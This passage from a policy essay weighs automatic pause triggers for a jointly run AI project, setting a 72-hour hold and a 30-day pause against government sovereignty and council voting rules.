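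Finke gives a similar reason to expect resistance. Governments may be more or less cautious than their experts, or may worry more about unemployment than about rogue AI. They would see a binding expert judgment as a loss of sovereignty, and some would refuse to join. An agreement with weaker pauses that includes all the important members might reduce the danger more than a strict one without them.

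Governments may also know things that the panel doesn't. A pause during a war or a large cyberattack could be disastrous, but a trigger written years earlier would apply regardless. Governments don't always need a trigger to move quickly, as the activation of NATO's defense plans in 2022 and the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable showed. A standing committee of ambassadors could meet within hours of an alert, even if the full council met only twice a year.

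These are good arguments against a long automatic stop, but weaker ones against a 72-hour hold, which gives ministers time to read the evidence and leaves them free to continue. The frightened governments in those two cases either agreed that something was wrong or had nobody else to persuade. In a joint AI project, the members would probably disagree about how dangerous the model was, and the run would continue while they argued.

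The 30-day pause is harder to defend on democratic grounds, because four of the ten governments could keep the run paused when the other six wanted to resume. Members who objected to this could keep the automatic hold and require six votes for any longer pause. But then, if the council split five to five, the run would resume at hour 72 even though the panel had confirmed that the model could break into the network.
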